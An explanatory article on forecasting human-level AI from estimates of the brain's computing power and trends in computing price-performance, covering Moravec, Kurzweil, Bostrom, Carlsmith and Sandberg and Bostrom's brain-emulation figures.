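# Forecasting human-level AI from Moore's law and estimates of the brain's computing power

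## How a forecast is made from a brain estimate and a computing trend

Human-level AI means a machine that can perform the tasks a human brain performs, about as well as the brain does. One way to predict when it will arrive is to estimate how much computation a brain carries out, then extend the trend of falling computing prices to the year when that much computation becomes affordable. People have made such forecasts since the 1970s. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, sorted through 95 dated predictions of AI and labelled this type "Moore's law hence AI".

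The best-known forecast of this kind comes from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects human-level AI by 2029. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gives dates from 2008 to 2201 for when $1 million would buy a computer able to run a software copy of a human brain, depending on how much biological detail the copy needs.

### Brains, units and exponential growth

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) outlines how signals pass between the brain's roughly 100 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving them. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane reaches a certain level, it jumps briefly. This pulse, called a spike, travels down a long fibre to the synapses, the junctions where the neuron meets other cells. There the spike can release chemicals that raise or lower the next neuron's voltage, by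 an amount that changes with the past activity of both cells. This outline suggests the most common way to estimate the brain's computing power, which is to multiply the number of synapses by the number of spikes each one receives per second and by the number of arithmetic operations a computer would need to imitate each event. Forecasters then use the result as their threshold, the amount of computing power they assume is enough for human-level AI.

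The usual unit of computing power today is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second (older sources write FLOPS). A floating-point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. The roboticist Hans Moravec counted in MIPS, millions of instructions per second, and Kurzweil counts in cps, calculations per second. Because the numbers are so large, forecasters usually write them as powers of ten. For example, 10¹⁵ is a 1 followed by fifteen zeros. Each factor of ten is called an order of magnitude.

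These units do not convert exactly. An instruction may only move data, while some chips do several arithmetic operations per clock cycle. When Sandberg and Bostrom compared computers rated in both MIPS and FLOP/s, the ratio varied by at least two orders of magnitude. Old forecasts in MIPS can therefore be compared only roughly with new ones in FLOP/s.

A forecast also needs a trend in price-performance, the computing power available per inflation-adjusted dollar. In 1965 Gordon Moore noted that the density of circuits on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted a doubling every two years from then on. "Moore's law" has since become a loose name for almost any steady exponential growth in computing. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, proposed using the name for price-performance because it can keep rising even if transistors stop shrinking.

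Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in each equal period, so the gains are small at first and very large later. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, Kurzweil pointed out that it took 90 years to build the first $1,000 computer capable of one MIPS, and that by the time he wrote, manufacturers were adding another MIPS to computers at that price every day. Growth at a constant rate forms a straight line on a graph whose vertical axis is marked in powers of ten, and the forecaster extends that line into the future.

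People usually quote the rate as a doubling time. When thresholds are in powers of ten, the decade time, which is the number of years the trend takes to grow tenfold, is easier to use. Growing tenfold takes about 3.32 doublings, so the decade time is about 3.32 times the doubling time. A doubling time of 12 months gives a decade time of 3.3 years, 18 months gives 5.0 years, and 30 months gives 8.3 years.

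### The formula

Let P₀ be the price-performance in a starting year t₀, in FLOP/s per dollar, and let B be the budget, the sum somebody will spend on the computer. In the starting year the budget buys B × P₀. If D is the decade time, then in a later year t it buys B × P₀ × 10^((t − t₀)/D). Setting this equal to the threshold C and solving for t gives the hardware date, the year in which the budget first buys the threshold:

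**hardware date = t₀ + D × log₁₀(C / (B × P₀))**

The logarithm is the number of tenfold increases needed to close the budget's initial shortfall, and each increase takes one decade time.

In an invented example, a dollar buys 10⁶ FLOP/s in 2000, the budget is $1 million, the threshold is 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and the decade time (how long it takes for the computing power a dollar buys to grow tenfold) is 5 years. In 2000 the budget buys 10¹² FLOP/s, which is a factor of 10⁴ below the threshold. Closing that gap takes four tenfold increases, or 20 years, so the hardware date is 2020.

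If only one input changes at a time, a threshold ten times higher moves the date to 2025, a budget of $1 billion brings it forward to 2005, and a decade time of 8.3 years instead of 5 pushes it back to 2033. A tenfold error in the threshold, the budget or the starting price always shifts the date by one decade time, however far off the date is, but an error in the growth rate shifts it more the further the trend has to run. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that exact numbers are not necessary because another order of magnitude adds only about five years. That is fair for a difference that small, but the thresholds in their table differ by as much as 28 orders of magnitude.

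Bostrom's 1998 paper provides an example that can be checked by hand. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second, and Bostrom's upper estimate for the brain was 10¹⁷, which is 4.8 orders of magnitude higher. The formula gives 2014 for a 12-month doubling time and 2022 for an 18-month one. The paper gives 2015 and 2024, and rounding roughly accounts for the differences. The calculation doesn't include a budget because it uses the speed of the fastest existing machine in place of B × P₀.

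*Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, applies the same formula to ranges instead of single numbers. It estimates that hardware would match the brain at the price of human labour between 14 years before the paper and 41 years after it, or roughly 2003 to 2058. A fuller calculation gave a 30% chance that the date had already passed. AI Impacts said it was not confident in these estimates, and the 55-year spread from the inputs alone gives good reason for that.

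### Five premises

The arithmetic is the easy part. To get from it to a prediction about AI, a forecaster has to accept five things:

1. Some amount of computation is enough to match what the brain does.
2. Researchers can estimate that amount.
3. The trend in price-performance continues.
4. Somebody spends the budget.
5. The software is ready when the hardware is, or after a known delay.

Most writers in this literature accept that enough computation would reproduce human intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom explicitly assume that a computer can compute whatever the brain does, or that any parts it cannot compute make no difference to behaviour. However, the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem in 1961 that no machine could match a mind, and a few scientists think the brain relies on quantum effects, an idea Bostrom considers implausible. The forecasts concern what a machine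 can do, not whether it would be conscious.

Whole brain emulation means running a software model of a scanned brain that behaves as the original does. It also requires a scale below which the modeller can leave out detail without changing what the brain does, a condition Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. They accept that emulation is infeasible if no such scale exists, in which case a forecast of when the hardware will be powerful enough would not predict when emulation will arrive.

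The computing power needed to match the brain is hard to estimate, even though the calculation is a simple multiplication. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, but he called the underlying figures back-of-the-envelope calculations. He also assumed that memory and data transfer speed would never be the bottleneck, although in practice they often are. Even small nervous systems are poorly understood. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

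The computing trend has a good record, but nobody knows how long it will last. Moravec (1998) recalled in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that experienced engineers wrote many articles in the mid-1970s warning that the trend would soon end, and that progress then sped up. Bostrom doubted that Moore's law had much predictive power beyond the next fifteen years or so. The last date in the 2008 table, 2201, depends on the trend holding for 193 years.

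The budget in the formula is a guess about what people will want to buy, and it is easy to overlook. Moravec thought the largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of the brain's computing power, but he asked why anyone would use a $20 million machine to make one artificial human when millions of real humans were available cheaply. He therefore assumed a budget of $1,000, which put the date in the 2020s.

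### Hardware dates and dates for human-level AI

Without the premise about software, the argument supports only a date for hardware, the year in which a given amount of money will buy a given amount of computation. That prediction could be exactly right even if no one had intelligent software to run on the hardware.

To forecast when human-level AI will arrive, forecasters must also estimate when the software will be ready, and they have done so in different ways. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) reconstructed an argument from Moravec and others that the software will probably follow within two decades once human-level processing power is cheap. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil predicts that $1,000 will buy one brain's worth of computation around 2023, six years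 before his date for human-level AI. He agrees that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient" and expects the study of the brain to supply the software. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) objects that he argues for fast progress in software without saying how many years it will take or how it compares with progress in hardware, so his argument cannot show that the software will be ready in time.

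Moravec argued from history that software would keep up with hardware. By his account, AI researchers had machines of only about 1 MIPS for several decades, and progress was slow. In the 1990s their computers passed 100 MIPS, and programs began to read text and recognise speech. Sandberg, reporting a talk with Shulman in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), wrote that better hardware had brought large gains in some fields, including chess and computer vision, but that the link between hardware and progress was weak in many others. A billionfold increase in hardware since 1970 had not produced an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence.

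Armstrong and Sotala distinguish achievements that come from grind, meaning lots of work and money, from those that require a new insight. People predict the first kind tolerably well, but nobody is good at predicting insights. A forecast that goes straight from computing power to AI assumes that AI requires only grind, which is justified only if the forecaster has shown that no new insights are needed. They found that forecasters often skipped this step.

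Emulation avoids part of the difficulty. Programmers copying a brain need a detailed scan and the rules by which each small part changes over time, but they do not need to know how the whole produces thought. Armstrong and Sotala counted emulation among the few cases where someone had argued convincingly that sustained effort would be enough. The software premise then becomes one about scanning and neuroscience. Machine learning changes the premise in another way, because training uses computation and data to produce software that nobody knows how to write by hand. Training takes far more computation than running the finished system, and the classic forecasts do not account for it.

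Human-level AI could arrive before the hardware date. A brain estimate, if it is right, gives an amount of computation that is enough, but a program that used its hardware more efficiently than the brain does could reach human level with less. For the narrower case of emulating a brain at a fixed level of detail, Sandberg and Bostrom present their figures roughly as the earliest possible dates.

If the software arrives after the hardware is ready, the hardware keeps getting cheaper in the meantime. With a decade time of 5 years (a tenfold fall in the price of computation every 5 years) and a delay of 20 years, the budget that once bought one brain's worth of computation buys ten thousand. Sandberg calls this surplus "hardware overhang". He thinks it makes a late arrival more dangerous than an early one, because the first human-level system could immediately run in many copies or much faster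 than a person. A system that arrived as soon as the hardware allowed would have to wait for more computers to do either.

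## Estimates of the brain's computing power

Published estimates of the brain's computing power differ by as much as 16 orders of magnitude. Researchers have based these estimates on the number of connections in the brain, the work done by one well-understood part of it, its energy supply, or its capacity to move signals. Carlsmith's 2020 study examined all four kinds of evidence.

### Counting connections

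Kurzweil's calculation is the simplest. In 1999 he took 10¹¹ neurons with 10³ connections each and allowed 200 calculations per second at every connection:

**10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second**

In a 1998 paper, Nick Bostrom assumed that the brain has 10¹¹ neurons, that each has 5,000 connections carrying 100 signals per second, and that each signal contains 5 bits of information. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he gave as 10¹⁷ operations per second. In 2017, the physicist Max Tegmark assumed the same number of neurons, with 10,000 connections each and one signal per second, and got 10¹⁵.

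Carlsmith collected nine calculations of this form, with results from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷. The results differ mainly because of different assumptions about synapse counts and firing rates. Their rough agreement is weak evidence because all nine would share any flaw in the basic approach.

The firing rate is the input most clearly in error. Kurzweil's 2005 book bases its rate on a reset time of five milliseconds, which is closer to a neuron's top speed than to its average. Spikes use energy, and the brain does not have enough for that many. Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second in each neuron of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and that 13 per second would take more than the whole body uses. Lennie estimated the actual average in the cortex at 0.16 per second. Older recordings probably gave too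 high an average because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells.

Carlsmith used an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spike per second for each neuron, although the experts he spoke to tended to use 1 to 10. At one spike per second, Kurzweil's other numbers give 10¹⁴ operations per second instead of 2 × 10¹⁶, and Bostrom's give 2.5 × 10¹⁵.

The number of operations to allow for each signal is harder to check. Most of these calculations allow one or a few. In 2005 Kurzweil allowed a thousand for a simulation detailed enough to reproduce a particular person's personality, which raised his figure to 10¹⁹.

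### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, avoided this guess by comparing a piece of the nervous system with programs that do a similar job. He chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it unusually well. Its output cable, the optic nerve, has about a million fibres. By Moravec's account each fibre reports edges or movement in its own small patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images per second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes:

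**100 instructions × 10⁶ detections × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS**

The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume. Multiplying by that factor gives 10⁸ MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Moravec's figure for the retina can also be scaled up by measures other than volume. He gives the retina 10⁸ neurons and the brain 10¹¹, so scaling by neuron count multiplies the figure by only 1,000, to 10¹². Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, a summary of his study, also considers mass, synapses and energy use. The factors range from 10³ to 10⁶, which puts the whole brain between 10¹² and 10¹⁵ on Moravec's retina figure.

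Moravec checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used special chips that did the work of a 3-million-MIPS general-purpose computer, about 1/30 of Moravec's figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, which would explain why the two were about evenly matched. The check is weak because nobody had measured that efficiency. A brain estimate ten times higher would have fitted the match just as well with an efficiency of 1/300.

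The larger problem is that the retina does more than detect edges and movement. It also anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected stimulus fails to appear, and adapts to different light levels. Researchers have since trained artificial neural networks to predict the spikes that the retina sends to the brain. By Carlsmith's rough calculation, such networks would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to cover a whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives this estimate little weight, partly because nobody has shown that a program needs to be so large to do the retina's job.

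The same method gives a rough estimate for the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ operations to classify a picture. People can recognise about ten pictures per second, so matching them would take about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. If the visual cortex did nothing else, and held between 1% and 10% of the brain's neurons, the whole brain would need only 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s. But the visual cortex also contributes to movement, prediction and learning, and in 2020 such networks still made mistakes that people do not, so the estimate needs correcting by an amount that can only be guessed.

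Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, made similar comparisons in 2019 with networks for recognising images, transcribing speech and translating text. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was probably enough to match the brain's basic capacity.

### Energy and communication

In 1989, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle estimated the number of signals in the brain from its energy use. A spike uses energy for every stretch of nerve fibre it travels along, so the brain's energy supply limits the total distance its spikes can cover in a second. Multiplying that distance by the number of synapses per unit of length gives about 2 × 10¹⁵ synaptic operations per second. Merkle also tried other methods. Counting synapses and firing rates directly gave 10¹⁶, and scaling up from the retina gave 10¹² to 10¹⁴, so his 1989 estimates spanned four orders of magnitude.

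Physics also sets a ceiling. According to Landauer's principle, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, erasing one bit of information must release a certain minimum of heat. The brain runs on about 20 watts. In 2016 Sandberg divided this by 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per operation and concluded that the brain can perform at most 1.6 × 10²² irreversible operations per second. (The standard formula gives nearer 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature, which lowers the ceiling to about 7 × 10²¹.)

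The brain almost certainly works far below this ceiling. Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the thermodynamic minimum energy. A single floating-point operation also consists of many simpler logical steps. However, the ceiling does not strictly limit what a computer needs to imitate the brain, because a physical process that uses very little energy can take an enormous amount of arithmetic to model in detail. Carlsmith thinks the computation needed is unlikely to exceed the ceiling, but he does not consider the argument conclusive.

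AI Impacts (2015) based its estimate on communication, measured in traversed edges per second (TEPS), which is how fast a computer can follow the links in a large network of points. It estimated that the brain performs between 0.18 × 10¹⁴ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. The few computers it examined had about 1.7 × 10⁹ TEPS per 10¹² FLOP/s. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform roughly 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

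The conversion is the weak step because it assumes that the brain performs nearly 600 arithmetic operations for every link a signal crosses. Engineers chose that ratio for some computers, and AI Impacts acknowledged that it had not investigated whether the brain's ratio is similar. The result is better read as the size of an ordinary computer that could move signals as fast as the brain does. Such a computer might have far more arithmetic power than it needed.

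### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith puts most weight on a more careful version of the connection count. His argument is that whatever happens inside a cell can affect behaviour only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduces those signals can therefore leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry. He divides the cost into three parts:

**total FLOP/s = standard neuron signalling + learning + other signalling**

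The first of standard signalling's two components is the effect of each spike when it reaches a synapse. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and 0.1 to 1 spike per second, the brain handles 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ of these events every second. In the simplest model, each event takes one operation, which adds the strength of the synapse to the receiving neuron's voltage. Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations per event to cover complications, such as the way a spike's effect rises and fades over several milliseconds. This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

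The other component is the neuron's "decision" whether to fire. There are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, so this might seem negligible. But a simulation usually has to update every neuron at every time step, often a thousand times a second or more, whether or not anything has happened. The cost depends on the model of the neuron:

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
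|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network, updated every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich model, a simplified spiking neuron | 13,000 | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, with equations for the flow of charged atoms through the membrane | 1.2 million | about 10¹⁷ |
| Deep neural network trained to copy a detailed model of a cortical cell | about 2 × 10¹⁰ | about 2 × 10²¹ |

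Carlsmith considers the Hodgkin–Huxley model more than enough and uses it as his upper figure, so the range for firing decisions is again 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

Learning is one of the largest uncertainties. Neuroscientists do not agree on how the brain learns, so Carlsmith looked at how much computation known learning methods require. The standard method for training artificial networks, which adjusts each connection in the direction that reduces the error, roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network. Simple biological learning rules need perhaps 3 to 5 operations per change to a synapse. Several experts were sympathetic to an estimate of 1 to 100 operations per spike arriving at a synapse, which stays within the same range. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording disagreed and suggested that the brain may also adjust its ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through a neuron's membrane.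 The brain has many more ion channels than synapses, so adjusting them would require correspondingly more computation.

The brain has other signals, including slow-acting chemicals that spread through whole groups of cells, and activity in glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Carlsmith accepts that some of them matter, but expects them to add little to the total because they are mostly slower, less precisely targeted or less frequent than spikes. Neurons that release the hormone oxytocin, for example, each release about one packet every few seconds.

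The result is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for signalling and learning together. Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ is in the middle of this range, and he puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is required below 10%. He finds the arguments for lower figures stronger than those for higher ones, but notes that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is necessary.

These figures are one person's judgement. Carlsmith's background is in philosophy, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates. Neuroscience also has few ways to test which details matter. Eric Jonas and Kording illustrated this problem in 2017 by applying standard methods of analysing brains to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor in which they could observe and alter everything. They found interesting patterns in the data, but the methods did not reveal how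 the chip processes information.

### How much a single neuron computes

The strongest evidence for a much higher figure is a 2020 study by Beniaguev and colleagues, which is the basis for the last row of the table. They trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one cell from the cortex. They needed seven layers with 128 channels each to do this accurately. When they removed NMDA receptors from the cell model, a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. This suggests that these receptors make the cell's response to its inputs much more complicated.

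At about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per cell, a brain of such cells would need 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, 2 million times Carlsmith's central figure. But the researchers expected that a smaller network could probably do the same job, and they were copying a model of a neuron rather than a living cell. They also required the network to predict both the cell's voltage and its individual spikes to the millisecond, and the brain may not need that much precision. Besides, something can be hard to predict without performing useful computation. Carlsmith's example is a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict but cannot do what a supercomputer does. Beniaguev and colleagues suggested testing a real neuron's abilities directly, by training it to do something that normally requires a deep network, such as recognising handwritten digits.

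Much of the disagreement concerns dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its input. Simple models treat them as wires, but in real cells they combine signals in more complicated ways and can produce their own spikes. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to the foundation that commissioned Carlsmith's study, argued that their tree shape limits how much computation this can add. Suppose a neuron sums 1,000 inputs and passes the total through one nonlinear step that takes 10 operations, for a total of 1,010 operations. If ten branches each sum 100 inputs and apply their own nonlinear step before the cell body combines the results, the total rises only to 1,120. Because the branches cannot outnumber the inputs, dendrites could multiply the number of operations by at most about 11.

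Carlsmith points out that this argument assumes the model already processes every input at every time step, whereas his own estimate counts computation for an input only when a spike arrives. If a computer had to update each branch every millisecond, whether or not a spike arrived, a hundred or a thousand branches could raise his total by a similar factor.

Small circuits provide some evidence for simple models. A circuit of about 30 neurons in the stomach of crabs and lobsters produces a rhythm that drives the stomach muscles, and researchers have reproduced this rhythm with fairly simple model neurons. One team simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of the circuit and found that very different settings produced similar behaviour, so a copy need not match every biological detail. Eve Marder, who has studied the circuit extensively, cautioned that most such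 models cannot reproduce its smooth changes between modes of operation.

*A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons 2025) reports that simulating a neuron with its synapses usually takes 1 to 10 million operations per second, or 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ for 10¹¹ neurons. The low end of this range is roughly the high end of Carlsmith's. However, these figures reflect the computing power modellers currently use, and Schons calls the requirement per neuron open-ended. No one has yet built a model of any brain that he would count as fully accurate.

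### The spread of published figures

Sandberg and Bostrom listed earlier estimates in an appendix to their 2008 report. Two of the largest come from people who looked for computation below the level of the synapse. The philosopher Paul Thagard suggested in 2002 that each of the brain's proteins might count as a processor. The physicist Jack Tuszynski considered microtubules, tiny protein tubes that help give cells their shape. In his 2006 calculation each building block of a tube stores a bit that can switch within nanoseconds. A selection from the list shows how the result depends on what the author chose to count:

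| Basis of the estimate | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Merkle: scaling up from the retina | 10¹²–10¹⁴ |
| Moravec: scaling up from the retina | 10¹⁴ |
| Merkle: energy cost of spikes | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Kurzweil: connections | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Bostrom: connections, 5 bits per signal | 10¹⁷ |
| Thagard: proteins | 10²³ |
| Tuszynski: microtubules | 10²⁸ |

The list contains mistakes, so its extremes may be unreliable. Carlsmith cites the same works by Thagard and Tuszynski for 10²¹ FLOP/s each, which is two and seven orders of magnitude lower, respectively, than the list's figures. Another entry gives 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for simulating 10¹¹ neurons, each divided into 10⁴ compartments, with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations in every compartment. It treats the 1,200 operations each compartment needs per millisecond as the number needed per second, so the correct total is about 10²¹ FLOP/s.

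AI Impacts, which reproduced the list, said that some of the estimates did not look credible. The microtubule figure assumes that microtubules compute and that their computation affects thought, but counting molecular states supports neither claim. Excluding the protein and microtubule estimates and correcting the compartment entry leaves most of the figures between 10¹² and 10¹⁸, which is still a millionfold range.

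### Three questions behind one number

Part of the remaining disagreement is not about the brain at all. People use the phrase "the computing power of the brain" for answers to three different questions:

1. How much computation would simulate the brain's parts?
2. How much would be enough to match its performance on tasks?
3. What is the least that any program would need to match that performance?

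The computing power needed to simulate a brain depends on how much detail the simulation has to include, and it has no natural upper limit. Moravec was estimating the computing power needed to match the brain's performance. His 10¹⁴ instructions per second allow only 1,000 for each neuron, which he acknowledged was probably too few to simulate a real one. He had in mind efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. The Hodgkin–Huxley model uses about 1,200 times as much computation per neuron, but the two figures are compatible because they answer different questions.

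Ordinary computing has the same distinction. Sandberg and Bostrom explain that a program that imitates an old computer reproduces what its processor and memory do with information. The program could also model the electronics inside each component, but that would take much more work and add little to the functions people care about.

The question about the minimum is the hardest, and studying the brain does not directly answer it. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only example is an old one nearby. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but counting them does not show how few would do. Evolution had to build the brain from cells, within limits on size and energy use, and could never start again with a new design. A programmer has none of those restrictions and might need far less computing power. However, the computer scientist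 Paul Christiano expected that the brain performs some tasks about as efficiently as possible while using most of its resources. For those tasks, the computing power the brain uses would be close to the minimum. Carlsmith did not investigate this possibility.

Because of this distinction, the common objection that neurons do not do arithmetic does not apply to estimates of sufficient computation. These are estimates of how much arithmetic would be enough for a computer to turn the same inputs into equally good outputs, by any internal process. The brain has no central clock, its signals are partly analog and noisy, and it does not store numbers in scientific notation, but the estimates do not depend on any of these facts. Similarly, if the old bridge in Carlsmith's analogy is made of steel, it makes little sense to ask how many bricks it is "equivalent" to, but an engineer can still work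 out how many bricks would carry the same traffic.

The objection does apply to careless use of the estimates. Saying that "the brain runs at 10¹⁶ operations per second" makes the number sound like a measurement of speed, as it would be for a processor, but it is a count of biological events multiplied by a guess at how much computation it takes to imitate each one. If the guess leaves out something the brain relies on, the total is too low to match the brain.

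Noise and chaos need not stop a simulation from matching a brain's performance. Sandberg and Bostrom note that even a system of three neurons can behave chaotically, so a simulation will eventually diverge from the brain it copies. But real brains work despite constant random disturbance. If the simulation's errors are smaller than that disturbance, it would behave as the original might on another occasion, which is enough to match its performance.

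### Memory and data transfer

A computer with enough FLOP/s also has to store the model and deliver data to its processors in time. Moravec assumed one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, or 100 million megabytes (100 terabytes) in total. He found that this matched his estimate of 100 million MIPS, since computers have traditionally had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS. The match depends heavily on the one-byte assumption. Schons gives 1 to 100 kilobytes for a digital neuron and its synapses, or 100 to 10,000 terabytes for a whole brain.

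Estimates of memory vary even more than estimates of speed. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer (not the physicist behind the energy limit) used experiments on how much people remember to calculate that they take in about 2 bits per second while awake. This gives a lifetime total of around 10⁹ bits, which would fit on a compact disc. Moravec's estimate for the brain's synapses is nearly a million times as large, but it measures physical storage rather than what people can recall. The largest figure in Sandberg and Bostrom's list is 10⁸⁴³² bits, from a 2003 paper that counted possible relations between neurons. As they point out, this far exceeds the information that any brain-sized object can physically contain.

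Moving the data can be harder than storing it. If a program reads one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses every millisecond, it must move 10¹⁷ bytes per second. If it reads only the synapses that have just received a spike, at an average of one spike per second, it must move only 10¹⁴ bytes per second, but the reads are scattered across memory, which most computers handle poorly. Sandberg and Bostrom found that the amount of memory a dollar could buy had grown tenfold every 4.8 years, while access times had taken 18.9 years to improve by the same factor. They suggested that emulations might therefore need many small processors, each with its own memory.

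People who have built large simulations have run into both limits. Eugene Izhikevich, the neuroscientist who devised the simplified neuron model, lacked the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the synapses in his brain simulation, so his program had to regenerate the anatomy at every time step. Schons describes a basic human-scale model run on about 14,000 graphics processors, the chips that also do most AI computing. Carlsmith gives 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a V100, a data-centre chip. If each processor could perform even a tenth of that, the machine had more than 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in total, over 100 times his central estimate for the brain. The model still ran 120 times slower than real time because the connections between the chips were too slow.

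## How fast computing has become cheaper

To turn an estimate of the brain's computing power into a date, a forecaster needs a growth rate for computing, and published rates differ widely. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that the performance of the fastest supercomputers grew tenfold every 3.7 years, while the floating-point performance a dollar buys grew tenfold every 7.7 years. People have called both trends Moore's law, but a gap of eight orders of magnitude would take about 30 years to close at the first rate and about 62 years at the second.

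### Five trends under one name

Moore counted transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. His 1965 figure of a doubling every year corresponds to a decade time of 3.3 years, and his 1975 figure of a doubling every two years corresponds to 6.6 years. The often-quoted 18 months is the average of these two doubling times, according to *Thermodynamic Computing* (2019). Transistor counts on real chips grew at close to the slower rate. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* gives 2,300 transistors for the first logic chip in 1971 and 42 million for the Pentium 4 in 2000, which works out to a decade time of 6.8 years.

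More transistors do not automatically make a computer faster, but for about thirty years they did because of Dennard scaling, a regularity named after the engineer Robert Dennard. As transistors shrank, they switched faster and the power each one used fell in proportion to its area, so a chip could hold more of them without giving off more heat. Sandberg and Bostrom found that the speed of ordinary computers, measured in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), grew tenfold every 7.1 years.

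The computing power that a dollar buys grew tenfold every 5.6 years, faster than the computing power of each machine, because computers were also getting cheaper. The difference between the two rates implies that the typical price of a computer in the data fell tenfold about every 26 years.

The top supercomputers improved even faster, because they run many processors in parallel and the number per machine was growing exponentially. Extra processors cost money, so this trend reflects both better technology and larger budgets. The TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers published twice a year since 1993, does not list the prices needed to separate the two.

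Total computing power grows fastest because it also reflects how many machines people buy. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of charts from a research group that tracks the industry, shows the combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter growing 2.5 times a year, or tenfold every 2.5 years. Most of the growth comes from higher spending. In Epoch AI's data on chip prices, buyers spent about $3.8 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, after inflation. Performance per dollar rose 2.5 times over the same period. Buyers therefore got about 40 times as much computing power, a factor of 16 from higher spending multiplied by 2.5 from better performance per dollar.

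The formula for a hardware date already includes the budget, so its growth rate should be that of price-performance. A forecaster who uses the supercomputer trend instead also assumes that someone will keep paying for larger machines.

The type of chip also matters. A central processing unit (CPU) is the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer. A graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed to draw video images, performs the same simple calculation on many numbers at once. Neural networks require this kind of calculation, so AI researchers have increasingly used GPUs since about 2010. AI chips gain more speed by calculating with shorter, less precise numbers.

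### The trends Sandberg and Bostrom fitted in 2008

Sandberg and Bostrom fitted a single exponential trend to several decades of data on ordinary computers. They found that MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 5.9 years. This narrow interval assumes a constant growth rate, but when they fitted 20-year periods separately, the times for tenfold growth clustered around 4.4, 8.7 and 3.5 years. Growth was slowest in the 1970s and 1980s, perhaps because manufacturers were putting weak processors into cheap home computers.

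They used the fastest and slowest of these clusters as the ends of their forecast range, 3.5 to 8.7 years, and later called it a 95% confidence range. That overstates its reliability, because the range shows only how much the rate had varied in the past and gives no probability that the future rate will fall inside it.

Floating-point performance per dollar, which matters more for simulating neurons, grew more slowly, and the data are more scattered. It took 7.7 years to grow tenfold, with an interval of 6.5 to 9.2 years, as measured by Linpack, a test in which a computer solves a large system of linear equations. Disc space per dollar grew tenfold in 3.5 years and memory per dollar in 4.8, but the time needed to fetch data from a disc took 29.3 years to fall by the same factor.

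### The longer record

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus extended the record back to people calculating by hand. He collected data on 253 devices and set the speed of manual arithmetic at one unit, roughly equivalent to adding two five-digit numbers in seven seconds. The cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006.

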